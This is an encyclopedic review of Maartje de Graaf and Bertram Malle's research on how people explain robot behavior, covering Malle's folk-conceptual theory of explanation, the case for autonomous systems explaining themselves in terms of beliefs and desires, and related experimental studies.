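# Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle on how people explain robot behavior

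## The theory of behavior explanation behind the work

Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle worked together at Brown University on whether people explain robot behavior the way they explain human behavior. De Graaf is a researcher in human-robot interaction who later moved to Utrecht University, and Malle is a psychologist who has been a professor at Brown since 2008. Their 2017 symposium paper, *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*, argued that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behavior, as Miller (2017) summarizes it in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. A short 2018 paper compared people's judgments of human and robot behaviors, and de Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, compared people's explanations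 of them.

All three papers use the folk-conceptual theory of behavior explanation, which Malle began to publish in the 1990s. It describes how people explain behavior using folk psychology, the everyday framework of beliefs, desires and intentions that they also use to predict it. Malle (1997) points out in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* that this framework determines how people think about behavior at all, but does not guarantee that their beliefs about any particular behavior are true. People can therefore apply it to things that have no mind. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) mentions machines, computers and a 1944 experiment in which viewers applied it to moving triangles, though he suspects that the viewers were partly picking up the experimenters' intention to make the shapes move like agents.

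### Intentional and unintentional behavior

The framework's most important distinction is between intentional action, which observers think an agent does on purpose, and behavior that merely happens to the agent. Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people short descriptions of 20 behaviors and asked how intentional each was. The raters agreed closely, and equally so with or without a definition of "intentional", which suggests that they already had the concept.

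Malle and Knobe found five conditions in people's concept of intentional action: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to perform it, and awareness of performing it. People mention skill only when they judge specific cases, not when they define acting intentionally. For example, they say someone intentionally made a penny land on heads only if there is evidence that the person has learned how, no matter how much the person wanted heads and tried for it.

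The rest of the theory depends on the distinction between intentional and unintentional behavior, because people explain the two differently. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, illustrate the difference with "Anne studied for the test all night because she wanted to do well" and "Anne was nervous about the test results because she wanted to do well." Both sentences cite the same desire, but it was Anne's reason for choosing to study, whereas it made her nervous without any choice on her part.

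Malle tested the link by asking a new group of students to explain the same 20 behaviors. The earlier group's ratings of intentionality closely predicted whether the new group would offer reasons or causes (r = .93). He then tested the reverse direction by supplying explanations for two ambiguous behaviors, driving above the speed limit and interrupting one's mother. Participants who read a reason judged the behavior intentional, while those who read a cause judged it unintentional. Explanations of robot behavior are therefore worth collecting because they show whether the speaker sees the behavior as intentional.

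### Four modes of explanation

An invented example illustrates the rest of the theory. A delivery robot in an office building has a parcel for the third floor. It drives past the lift and takes a long ramp up, and a visitor asks the staff why it avoided the lift.

Suppose first that the robot was heading for the lift's open door and slid past it by accident. "It skidded on a wet floor" is then a cause explanation, which explains unintentional behavior by what brought it about. Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, the manual for sorting explanations that people give in their own words, notes that asking "What for?" about such behavior makes no sense.

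Now suppose that the staff think the robot took the ramp on purpose. "It wanted to save time" is a reason explanation: it cites a belief or desire in light of which the agent chose the action. Malle attaches two assumptions to reasons. One is subjectivity, meaning that the agent must have been aware of the reason, at least dimly. If someone tells us that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room, and adds that Anne did not know he had helped, the explanation collapses. The other assumption is rationality. The reasons have to make the action a sensible thing to do, by a piece of practical reasoning that for the robot would go like this:

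- It wanted to save time.
- It believed that the ramp would be quicker than the lift.
- Therefore it intended to take the ramp.

People rarely recite the whole argument. They give one premise and trust the listener to supply the rest.

"It was programmed to be cautious" also explains something done on purpose, but it is a causal-history explanation, which cites what lay behind the agent's reasons, such as character, upbringing or, here, programming. The programming gave rise to the robot's reasons, whatever they were, but the speaker does not suppose that the robot reasoned "I was programmed to be cautious, so I should avoid the lift". Similarly, someone who says that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy does not suppose that Kim considered her own laziness when deciding. Neither of Malle's two assumptions applies, because the agent may know nothing of the background and the background need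 not make the action reasonable. People resort to causal-history explanations when they know the type of agent or the type of action but not the particular reasons, so they use them more for other people than for themselves, and more for groups than for individuals.

The remaining answer, "it had a map of the building", explains how the robot reached the third floor without the lift, but not why it wanted to avoid the lift. Malle calls this an enabling-factor explanation, which takes the intention as given and explains how the action succeeded, through skill, effort, equipment or opportunity. Such explanations are uncommon unless the action is hard or its motive is obvious. In one study that Malle reports, people gave them for 40% of such actions and for 6% of easy ones with less obvious motives. Reasons are the default way to explain intentional actions and make up about 80% of explanations.

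In the manual, coders distinguish the four modes by answering a short series of questions. If the explainer does not see the behavior as intentional, the explanation is a cause. If the explainer does see it as intentional, an explanation of only how the action succeeded is an enabling factor. An explanation that also covers the intention behind the action is a reason if the agent had its content in mind when forming that intention, and a causal history otherwise. The coder has to answer from the explainer's point of view, even where the coder would have judged the behavior differently.

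### Types of explanation, and their wording

Each mode has its own types. The main types of reason are desire reasons, which state what the agent wanted to bring about ("it wanted to save time"), and belief reasons, which state what the agent thought was true ("it thought the lift was broken"). In the manual, a desire is a state that events can fulfil, while a belief is one that can be true or false. The manual also has a smaller class of "valuings", such as liking or enjoying something.

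Belief reasons tend to include details of a decision, such as the options the agent rejected or the consequences it foresaw, and they draw attention to the agent's thinking, while desire reasons draw attention to what the agent lacks. Desires are also easier for an onlooker to guess, because the onlooker can often infer them from general knowledge of how people live, whereas a belief may depend on something that only the agent noticed.

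Causes, causal histories and enabling factors are also divided into traits and non-traits. The manual counts lasting physical characteristics as traits, so worn wheels that slip on any smooth surface would be a trait, while a wet floor is not. "It was programmed to be cautious" is harder to classify because it mentions both a cautious disposition and how the robot acquired it. In the manual's closest human example, a woman was polite to her guests because she had been taught to be, and this is not classified as a trait.

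The speaker's last choice is whether to word a reason with a mental state marker, a verb such as "thinks" or "wants" that explicitly presents the reason as a state of the agent's mind. "It wanted to save time" and "to save time" give the same desire reason, with and without the marker. Likewise, "it thought the lift was broken" and "the lift was broken" give the same belief reason.

"The lift was broken" can explain why the robot chose the ramp only if the robot had registered the fault and taken it into account, even though the sentence mentions only the building. Suppose a member of staff said that the robot avoided the lift because it was broken, then added that the robot had no information about the fault. The listener would still not know why the robot avoided the lift, as with Anne and the painted room. The manual's rule of thumb is that an explanation is a belief reason if its content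 was likely in the agent's thoughts at the time of deciding, whether or not it contains a verb of thinking. On Malle's theory, then, a person can attribute a belief to a robot in a sentence that does not mention the robot's mind, or even the robot. A count of words like "thinks" and "knows" would miss such attributions, and the later studies of robots depend on coders recognising them.

Malle and colleagues explain that speakers endorse a belief when they state it without a marker such as "it thought", and distance themselves from the belief when they include one. Someone who says "it thought the lift was broken" hints that the lift may have been working. Markers on desires have no such effect, at least in English, because "it wanted to save time" and "to save time" are too similar in form for the difference to signal anything.

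Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that findings like Malle's do not show that people think of beliefs as inner states that produce behavior. The findings fit equally well with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that mentioning a belief places an action within a wider pattern of living. The coding scheme is compatible with either view, but on Ryle's, "attributing a mental state" need not mean attributing an inner cause.

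### What "person" and "situation" leave out

Malle developed these categories in opposition to attribution theory, which had dominated the psychology of explanation since the 1960s. In *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015) describe the theory's guiding metaphor of people as "intuitive scientists" who work out whether a behavior reflects something unique about the person or is a typical reaction to the situation. Attribution theorists therefore sorted explanations into person causes and situation causes. Malle traces this scheme to a misreading of the psychologist Fritz Heider, who in 1958 had distinguished personal from impersonal causality. On Malle's reading, Heider meant the difference between intentional and unintentional behavior, but his successors thought he meant the difference between causes inside and outside the person.

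The delivery robot example shows what is lost when a coder has only two categories. The right-hand column of the table sorts each answer by its surface wording, as such a coder might.

| Answer | Mode | Type | Wording | Person or situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It wanted to save time" | Reason | Desire | Marked | Person |
| "To save time" | Reason | Desire | Unmarked | Person |
| "It thought the lift was broken" | Reason | Belief | Marked | Person |
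| "The lift was broken" | Reason | Belief | Unmarked | Situation |
| "It was programmed to be cautious" | Causal history | Borderline trait | – | Person |
| "It had a map of the building" | Enabling factor | Non-trait | – | Person |
| "It skidded on a wet floor" | Cause | Non-trait | – | Situation |

Attribution theory classes both the broken lift and the wet floor as situation causes, although one answer credits the robot with a decision and the other describes an accident. It also reclassifies a belief reason from person to situation when the speaker drops "it thought". Malle and colleagues give the example of a woman who yelled at someone "because he broke the window" or "because it was so hot outside". Attribution theory calls both of these situation causes, but she had the window in mind when she yelled, while the heat only put her in a state to yell. Knobe and Malle (2002) observe in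 *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* that narrowing "person" to lasting traits does not help. If a man ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room, the explanation then fits neither category.

There is also evidence that the lost distinctions matter. A famous claim of attribution theory was that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by disposition. When Malle pooled 173 studies of this claim, the average effect was close to zero, though it reached a modest 0.32 standard deviations in the 20 studies that had coded free explanations instead of using rating scales. Malle and colleagues then looked for differences using the new categories. In the first of their six studies, 139 students recalled behaviors of their own and of others and wrote down how they had explained them. For their own intentional actions, they gave more reasons and fewer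 causal histories than for other people's (a difference of 0.61 standard deviations), more beliefs relative to desires (0.60), and fewer markers on those beliefs (1.20). Sorting the same explanations into person and situation showed no reliable difference. The researchers tested their own theory with their own coding scheme, but the comparison is fair because they also applied the rival theory's categories to the same answers.

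*How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) proposes a different replacement from Malle's. It has seven categories, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions, which serve as kinds of both behavior and explanation. De Graaf and Malle used Malle's categories, and another scheme might have divided the same answers differently.

### Why people explain behavior

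People explain behavior to find meaning in it when they themselves wonder why it occurred, and to manage social interaction when they expect someone else to wonder. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Thellman and de Graaf, adopts these two purposes from Malle and Knobe.

People explain different behaviors to themselves than they do in conversation. In thought protocols from students and in three novels, Malle and Knobe found that people wondering about themselves mostly wondered about things they had not done on purpose (73%), presumably because they already knew their reasons for the rest. When people wondered about others, they mostly wondered about intentional actions (67%). In conversation, people mainly explain intentional actions, including their own, because they have to answer the listener's question.

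The social purpose also affects which explanation a speaker chooses. A racquetball player who has hit an opponent says "I didn't see you", a cause explanation that presents the blow as an accident and limits the blame. People who want an agent to look rational give more reasons, especially belief reasons. People who want to play down deliberation and responsibility use causal histories. If the robot delivered its parcel late and a customer complained, an operator could make the detour sound sensible by answering "the lift was broken". "It thought the lift was broken" would leave open the possibility that the robot was wrong, and "it was programmed to be cautious" would shift the customer's attention from the robot's decision to its programmers.

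## The argument that autonomous systems should explain themselves as people do

Explainable AI is research on making the decisions and behavior of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it deals with programs that classify or score data, such as a model that rejects loan applications. In 2017 two papers considered what systems that act on their own should be able to explain. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, by Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), used "explainable agency" to mean an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. They had in mind a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, or a commander whose military robot abandons a high-priority goal for another. They argued that such an agent should explain itself in terms of beliefs, goals and activities, even if it stores its information in another form.

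De Graaf and Malle's symposium paper reached a similar conclusion from the psychology of explanation. It concerns "autonomous intelligent systems", their term for virtual agents and robots that act without step-by-step human control. The argument has four premises:

1. People will regard most autonomous intelligent systems as intentional agents.
2. They will therefore explain these systems' behavior with the framework they use for human behavior, and expect explanations in the same terms.
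3. Explanations in that framework are the ones people understand.
4. People who understand a system's behavior are more likely to form a correct mental model of the system and to calibrate their trust in it.

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its abilities justify. Suppose the office delivery robot is punctual except at lunchtime, when crowds in the corridors hold it up. Someone with calibrated trust gives it urgent parcels at ten o'clock but carries them by hand at noon. Someone who trusts it too much uses it at noon as well, and someone who trusts it too little never uses it. If the robot explains a delay with "I thought the people in front of me would not let me past", staff learn what holds it up and can predict when it will be late again.

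Thellman and de Graaf restated the proposal in 2022 and explained that, to give such answers, the robot would have to distinguish its intentional actions from accidents and give reasons for the actions and causes for the accidents. If it said that it skidded because it wanted to save time, it would present an accident as a decision.

Miller cites the 2017 paper in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* but concludes more cautiously that models of how people explain behavior to each other are a good starting point for designing systems that explain themselves. According to Malle's publication list at Brown University, he and de Graaf organised a workshop on explainable robotic systems with Anca Dragan and Tom Ziemke at the 2018 human-robot interaction conference, and the four introduced a journal special issue of the same name in 2021.

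### Which systems people treat as agents

De Graaf and Malle's 2019 study supports the first two premises for robots, but it is less obvious that people treat software without a body as an intentional agent. They certainly do not treat every machine as one. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as having beliefs and desires, while taking the design stance means relying on knowledge of what its makers built it to do. The design stance is enough to predict a toaster, but when the Go champion Lee Sedol played the program AlphaGo, he could not work out its moves from its code and had to consider what a rational opponent who wanted to win would do.

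Chatbots have no body either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a particularly clear case of software that invites the intentional stance. It cites Cappelen and Dever's observation that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, but persists with large language models.

A program that only classifies, such as a network that labels X-rays, has no motives to report, and a doctor who asks why it flagged a scan probably wants to know which part of the image mattered. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, suggest that a rejected loan applicant may well expect an explanation that mentions goals, but these would be the bank's goals rather than the program's. They also describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a program that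 judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants preferred "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" to an explanation of what had put the person over the limit.

The first premise therefore seems to depend on whether behavior looks goal-directed, not on whether the system has a body. Simple classifiers do not refute De Graaf and Malle's argument, because their definition already excludes them, but this means the argument covers only part of explainable AI.

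### Whether people want such explanations from machines

People may explain a robot's behavior by beliefs and desires only because they don't know how it works. Someone who says that a car "doesn't want to start" would still rather hear about the battery from a mechanic. Thellman and de Graaf argue that since people readily explain robots in folk-psychological terms, "it stands to reason" that they will be comfortable when robots explain themselves that way too. In two experiments, researchers studied how people react to such explanations.

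Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, showed 97 people online videos of six robot behaviors that people in a pilot study had found surprising. The robot stated its action, gave a reason (a strategy or a need), or did both. A robot on its way to recharge, for example, might say "I am driving to the charger", "I need energy" or "I am driving to the charger because I need energy". Every type of explanation made the behaviors more understandable and more desirable to viewers. Stange and Kopp add in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (2023) that understandability rose significantly for every behavior except the one that was already clearest. Desirability rose significantly for three of the four behaviors that viewers had disliked, but not for those they already liked.

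These results support de Graaf and Malle only in part. Stating the action helped about as much as giving a reason, and only the two together did better. Perhaps naming a puzzling movement already reveals its goal. All the explanations came from one folk-psychological model, so a technical explanation might have done equally well. People who benefit from explanations may still not ask for them. In a later study with a robot that answered questions about its behavior, participants hesitated to ask, even though the researchers had told them to.

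Gyevnar and colleagues did compare different kinds of explanation. They showed 54 Americans short animated videos of a blue car in traffic, seven each from a set of 14. In one, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. For half the participants the researchers called it a "self-driving car", and for the others just a "car". Participants described what the car did and then answered three questions:

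- Why did it take these actions over others to reach its goal? (The researchers call this a teleological prompt, because it asks for a purpose.)
- How did the situation influence it? (mechanistic)
- What changes would have made it act differently? (counterfactual)

Another 382 people rated the 986 answers to these three questions on five-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for detail, completeness and satisfaction into a single measure of quality.

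Teleological and mechanistic answers both scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10, so asking for a purpose did not produce better explanations than asking about influences. But the more raters thought an answer addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality, whichever question it answered. This predicted quality better than any other feature the researchers measured.

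The tie between teleological and mechanistic answers is less of a problem for de Graaf and Malle than it looks, because some of the mechanistic answers may have been reason explanations too. The raters judged how far each answer addressed goals, desires and intentions, but not beliefs. One highly rated mechanistic answer was that two pedestrians waiting to cross had influenced the car. In Malle's scheme, this could be a belief reason without a mental state marker, like "the lift was broken", if the speaker thought the car had noticed the pedestrians and stopped for them.

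Explanations written about a "self-driving car" received similar ratings to those written about a "car", for quality and for how much they addressed goals. The data were about 50 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that there is no penalty for explaining a machine's behavior by its purposes. However, they varied the label only for the people who wrote the explanations, while raters were always asked about a self-driving car. The experiment therefore shows that people explain the two similarly, but not that they would accept the same explanation equally from a machine and from a human driver.

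### Whether understandable explanations are accurate

De Graaf and Malle's fourth premise requires more than that listeners find an explanation satisfying. Gyevnar and colleagues also asked raters whether each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car and when not to. On this question, the advantage of teleological over counterfactual explanations shrank to 0.04, and the confidence interval included zero. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people predict what the car would do.

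Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, did test whether people could predict a robot's behavior. They left a robot unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for four days, where it tried to start conversations with passers-by. It chose whom to address by how close they were, whether they were looking at it and how confidently it had detected them. People who approached it saw a picture of its last decision on its tablet, with one of three texts. The first only described the decision ("I tried to get Person A to talk to me"), the second added a reason ("because they were looking at me"), and the third also said what the robot would have done otherwise. Participants then predicted what the robot would do if another person were there too. They scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one.

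| Text | Participants | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Description and reason | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Description, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

In Love and colleagues' regression, the reason significantly improved predictions, but adding the counterfactual removed the benefit. The evidence is weak because the gap between the first two groups is less than a fifth of a standard deviation and each person answered only one question. The study also did not compare everyday reasons with technical ones. Its explanations cited gaze, distance, engagement and detection, and contained no verbs such as "want" or "believe".

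The robot chose whom to address by multiplying its confidence in detecting each person by a measure of that person's engagement and picking the highest score. Love and colleagues suggest that the counterfactuals may have misled people about the robot's intentions. Someone who reads that the robot would have addressed Person C if C had been more engaged may conclude that it would have preferred C and settled for A.

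An explanation can be easy to understand and still misdescribe how a system works. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) deals with the gap between what an explanation is meant to communicate and what people understand from it. Bridewell gives the example of people who said that AlphaGo "discovered" or "understood" something when it made a surprising move. Such words sound like an explanation, but readers have to guess how they apply to the program. Engineers have trained neural networks to turn a program's states and actions into the kind of remarks people make while doing the same task. This produces natural explanations quickly, but they are somewhat less accurate. Gyevnar and colleagues add that a company could use such language after a car accident to draw attention away from the car's designers.

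*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) suggests a reply. People explain why someone voted or kept a promise by citing that person's intentions, and leaving out the neurons does not make the explanation wrong. The best explanation of why an AI system acted may also be in terms of goals. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, argues that artificial agents lack genuine mental states, but that attributing intentions to them is ethical as long as it remains obvious that they are artificial.

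This reply works only if the goals in the explanation actually guided the system's behavior. A robot that always gives a sensible reason, whether or not it acted on that reason, would be easy to understand but would lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. De Graaf and Malle's argument therefore also needs the premise that a system can report the reasons it acted on.

### Building beliefs, desires and intentions into systems

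A system can satisfy that premise if it makes decisions using something like beliefs and desires. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) frameworks, which date from the 1980s and 1990s, give a program explicit representations of what it treats as true, the goals it should achieve and the actions it has committed to. An explanation can then cite the representations that led to the action.

Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, applied BDI principles to the robot Pepper. They gave it five needs, including energy and social contact, and also had it keep track of two needs of the user. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that grows over time. The robot estimates the level *n* of each need after each possible plan and chooses the plan with the lowest value of

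*f* = Σ *w n*²,

where *w* is the importance of the need. Squaring makes the robot give priority to its most pressing needs. Suppose that only energy and social contact matter, and matter equally. If recharging would leave them at 0.2 and 0.6, *f* is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. If approaching a user would leave them at 0.9 and 0.1, *f* is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the robot recharges.

The robot records its choice and the needs at that moment. If a user asks why it is driving away, it states its intention, and if the user asks for more, it adds the need behind the intention. This explanation is accurate because the need did determine the choice. But listeners may infer too much from it. Bridewell points out that BDI terms mean much less than the everyday words. If you know what a person is planning, you can predict which objects and events will matter to them, but a BDI program's "intention" may have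 no such effect on its attention.

Systems that learn by trial and error usually have no explicit intentions to report. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead infers intentions from what such a system does. Take a self-driving car that might hit a pedestrian. Let *P* be the probability of a collision given how the car behaves, and let *P*max and *P*min be the highest and lowest probabilities it could have brought about. The difference *P*max − *P*min shows how much influence the car had. The "intention quotient",

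(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min),

shows how close the car came to behaving as if it were trying to cause the collision. If it could have made a collision anywhere from 10% to 90% likely and actually made it 20% likely, the quotient is 0.125, which suggests that a collision would be an accident. Such a measure could help a learned system distinguish its actions from its accidents, as de Graaf and Malle require. It shows only that the behavior fits a goal, however, and not that the system represents the goal internally.

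*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which cites Malle's work, also uses intentions to answer "what", "how" and "why" questions about agents whose workings are opaque. *Active Inference* (2026) defines agency as requiring actions that are intentional, rational and explainable, and it counts actions as explainable only if the agent's mental states cause them. The paper proposes looking for all three properties in agents that act according to a model of the world.

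### Practical difficulties

A robot may explain its reasons badly even when the reasons it has to report are accurate. Thellman and de Graaf listed seven difficulties in 2022. Two are that the robot must use everyday language and must treat actions and accidents differently. The other five concern what the robot should say and when.

Robots perceive the world differently from people, which can make their explanations hard to understand. A robot in a university entrance hall sometimes explained that it was not confident in its "detection of Person A's skeleton". This was accurate, but few passers-by would know that the robot recognised people by estimating the positions of their joints. Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots refer to things in a way that lets people identify them.

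The robot also has to choose which reason to give, since people don't want to hear every belief, goal and rejected option behind a decision. People who ask why an agent did something often want to know why it did not do something else, but they rarely name the alternative. A visitor who asks why a delivery robot took the ramp may mean "instead of the lift" or "instead of waiting for me", and these call for different answers. The best answer may also depend on whether the visitor expected the behavior.

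A badly timed explanation can also make people think worse of the robot. Stange and colleagues report an earlier finding that robots should explain undesirable behavior after acting rather than before.

Another difficulty is that a robot can't explain a particular action just by knowing how desires generally lead to actions. It has to identify the specific desire behind the action, and Thellman and de Graaf think this takes broad common-sense knowledge, which is notoriously hard to give to machines.

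Finally, people adjust their explanations to what the listener already knows, often without asking. A staff member who sees a visitor look at the "out of order" sign on the lift doesn't need to mention that the lift is broken. A robot may miss the glance, and it is unclear how else it would learn what the visitor knows.

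## How people explain the same behavior in humans and in robots

If researchers collected explanations of a woman phoning a friend and of a robot bumping into a chair, they would get reasons for the woman's behavior and causes for the robot's. This difference would come from the behaviors rather than the agents, because phoning is intentional and bumping into things usually isn't.

Using the same behavior for both agents does not fully solve this problem, because people may think it is intentional in one agent but not in the other. If people suspect that a robot dropped a plate on purpose but assume that a person dropped it by accident, they will give more reasons for the robot's behavior. They would still explain both agents' behavior in the same way, giving reasons for what they think is intentional and causes for what they think is not.

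### Finding comparable behaviors

In a two-page paper from 2018, de Graaf and Malle prepared for a fair comparison of how people explain human and robot behavior. They asked people to rate how intentional, surprising and desirable behaviors were when described as performed by either a human or a robot. Surprise and desirability matter because, as Stange and Kopp note, people tend to explain events that are surprising and negative.

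The "robust set of behaviors" in the paper's subtitle consists of behaviors that people judged similarly for humans and robots, so these judgments could not account for it if people later explained the behaviors differently. The subtitle's "discrepancies" are behaviors that people judged very differently for humans and robots. De Graaf and Malle suggested that people may apply norms and stereotypes to humans that they do not apply to robots.

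Discrepancies like these are easy to miss, as an experiment from the previous year shows. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, gave 90 university students pictures and one-line descriptions of "Ellis" in a kitchen. Ellis was a person for 47 of them and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Four of the eight behaviors were desirable, such as making a fantastic cake or mopping the floor, and four were undesirable, such as burning the cake or lying about having cooked the dinner. The researchers added pictures because people with no experience of robots might otherwise have imagined a person. They still had to exclude one student who had overlooked the robot in the picture.

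On a seven-point scale, the students rated the person's behavior 4.14 for intentionality and the robot's 4.16. This looks like a perfect match, but two opposite differences cancel out. The desirable behaviors seemed slightly more intentional in the person (5.40 against 5.00, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations). The undesirable ones must therefore have averaged about 2.9 for the person and 3.3 for the robot. That gap narrowly missed significance overall, but it was significant for burning the cake, breaking a glass and being frustrated over cooking, at about 0.6 standard deviations each. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages and the discussion agree on this one.)

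Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more malevolent than humans. However, the ratings are so low that they better fit the weaker claim that the students mostly thought the robot's mishaps were accidents, but were less sure of this than they were about the person's.

The students also thought the robot had less control over what it did (4.08 against 4.61, or 0.26 standard deviations). The gap was widest for lying (0.84) and being happy (0.76). It was not especially wide for breaking a glass, although the robot had clumsy fingers.

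The students also agreed less with each other about the robot's control than about the person's. The reliability of the group's average rating, on an index where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the person and 0.88 for the robot. Thellman and colleagues call both figures excellent. An average over more than forty people can be reliable even when individuals differ a great deal, so the robot's score doesn't by itself show that people were highly confident in their view of the robot, as the researchers infer. For a pair of individual raters, the equivalent figures are about 0.4 and 0.15, so two students would often have disagreed about how much control the robot had.

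### Which explanations people give

In their 2019 study, de Graaf and Malle asked people to explain human and robot behaviors in their own words and analysed the answers with Malle's categories. The main result, as Thellman and de Graaf summarise it, was that people used the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans. They explained the intentional actions of both by beliefs, desires and causal histories, rather than giving only causes for what the robot did. De Graaf and Malle also found that people used some of the tools at somewhat different rates for robots, and took this as a sign that people have specific expectations of robots.

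Explaining behavior by saying "It was programmed to" is natural only for a machine. De Graaf and Malle proposed a category for explanations that mention a robot's programming, and later researchers adopted it. As a causal history, such an explanation is compatible with the robot having had reasons, though it may sound like a refusal to treat the robot as an agent.

Thellman and colleagues studied the same question using ready-made explanations. The students rated how plausible it was that each behavior had each of seven causes, taken from the 2015 model, whose categories include goals, dispositions and temporary states. This gave 56 comparisons between the person and the robot. Twelve showed a significant difference, ranging from 0.48 to 0.68 standard deviations, while chance alone would produce about three significant differences. Nine of the twelve involved goals or dispositions. The table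 gives the average ratings for five of the behaviors.

| Behavior | Goal, person | Goal, robot | Disposition, person | Disposition, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mops the floor | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Lies about having cooked | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Makes a fantastic cake | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Burns the cake | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Breaks a glass | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The differences in goals follow the differences in intentionality. Students found a goal more plausible for the robot's burnt cake and broken glass, and they also thought these behaviors were more intentional in the robot. This would happen if they explained both agents by the same rules but judged differently what the robot and the human had done on purpose. De Graaf and Malle's matched behaviors were meant to remove this ambiguity.

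The lower ratings for dispositions are harder to explain away, because they appear for both desirable and undesirable behaviors. People may think that robots have no lasting character, or that a robot's character has less effect on what it does. But the Swedish questionnaire used a word that can also mean "personality trait", so the students may only have been reluctant to say that a robot has a personality. The students who saw the person also rated their own technical competence higher than those who saw the robot (4.80 against 4.20), so the two groups were not perfectly matched.

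### Robots that look more or less human

If people explain robots as they explain humans, perhaps this is only because the robots look human. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested this with 180 people in the UK. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots, which they were told was an autonomous household robot. The robots came from a database that scores robots for human likeness from 0 to 100:

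- Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single arm with a gripper (9.85)
- Nao, a humanoid robot (45.92)
- Nadine, a very lifelike robot (96.95)

Participants read about ten household actions, drawn at random from 26, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each. In a pilot, the question "How should the robot explain this action" had led to answers that explained nothing, such as "Try this cafe" for a robot that had suggested a café. Kopecka and Such therefore changed the question to "Why did the robot do it?"

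Kopecka and Such classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, perceive, desire, feel or choose. By this measure, 64% of explanations were anthropomorphic for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The number of such explanations a person gave rose significantly but weakly with the robot's human likeness (rank correlation 0.18). No specific kind, such as explanations implying thought or desire, showed a significant trend on its own. They also ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran, so the overall trend needs confirming. The high starting point is more striking than the rise, since nearly two thirds of explanations implied a mental capacity even for the Toyota robot, which looks almost nothing like a person.

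The instructions probably contributed to this. Participants were told that the robot was autonomous and were asked what it would say about its own actions, which already suggests that it plans and knows why it acted.

Appearance had a clearer effect on some other explanations. People mentioned sensors and scanning more often for the Toyota robot than for the other two. Kopecka and Such suspect that people did this to resist treating it as human while still recognising that it reacts to its surroundings. The more human the robot looked, the less often people expected it to say that the user had asked it to do something. Appearance did not affect how often they expected it to mention its programming.

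Of the 1,800 explanations, only four mentioned a feeling ("The robot was fed up of being inside") and two mentioned a choice between alternatives. Kopecka and Such connect the scarcity of feelings in the explanations with earlier findings that people readily attribute thought and action to robots but seldom attribute experience to them. The tasks may be just as important, since few people would explain doing their own laundry by their feelings. Without a human comparison group, it is impossible to know whether four is unusually low. An explanation like "to save money" can imply a rejected alternative without naming it, so the scarcity of explicit choices does not mean that people think robots cannot choose.

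### What free answers reveal, and what coders add

People who rate ready-made explanations may accept ones they would never have thought of. In Thellman and colleagues' study, students rated "an outcome" as a plausible cause of all eight behaviors, with averages between 5.1 and 6.0 for both the human and the robot. One of the behaviors was burning a cake, and it is hard to say what outcome would cause that. Asking people to explain behavior in their own words shows which explanations they think of themselves.

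People also make distinctions that a fixed list may leave out. None of the seven causes was "a belief". The nearest equivalent may have been "an attribute of someone or something in Ellis' environment", which students rated 3.7 for the person who mopped the floor and 4.7 for the robot. The students may have meant that the robot saw the floor was dirty and decided to clean it, which is a belief reason, or that dirt automatically triggered the mopping. A free answer such as "it noticed the floor was dirty" would have helped to show which they meant.

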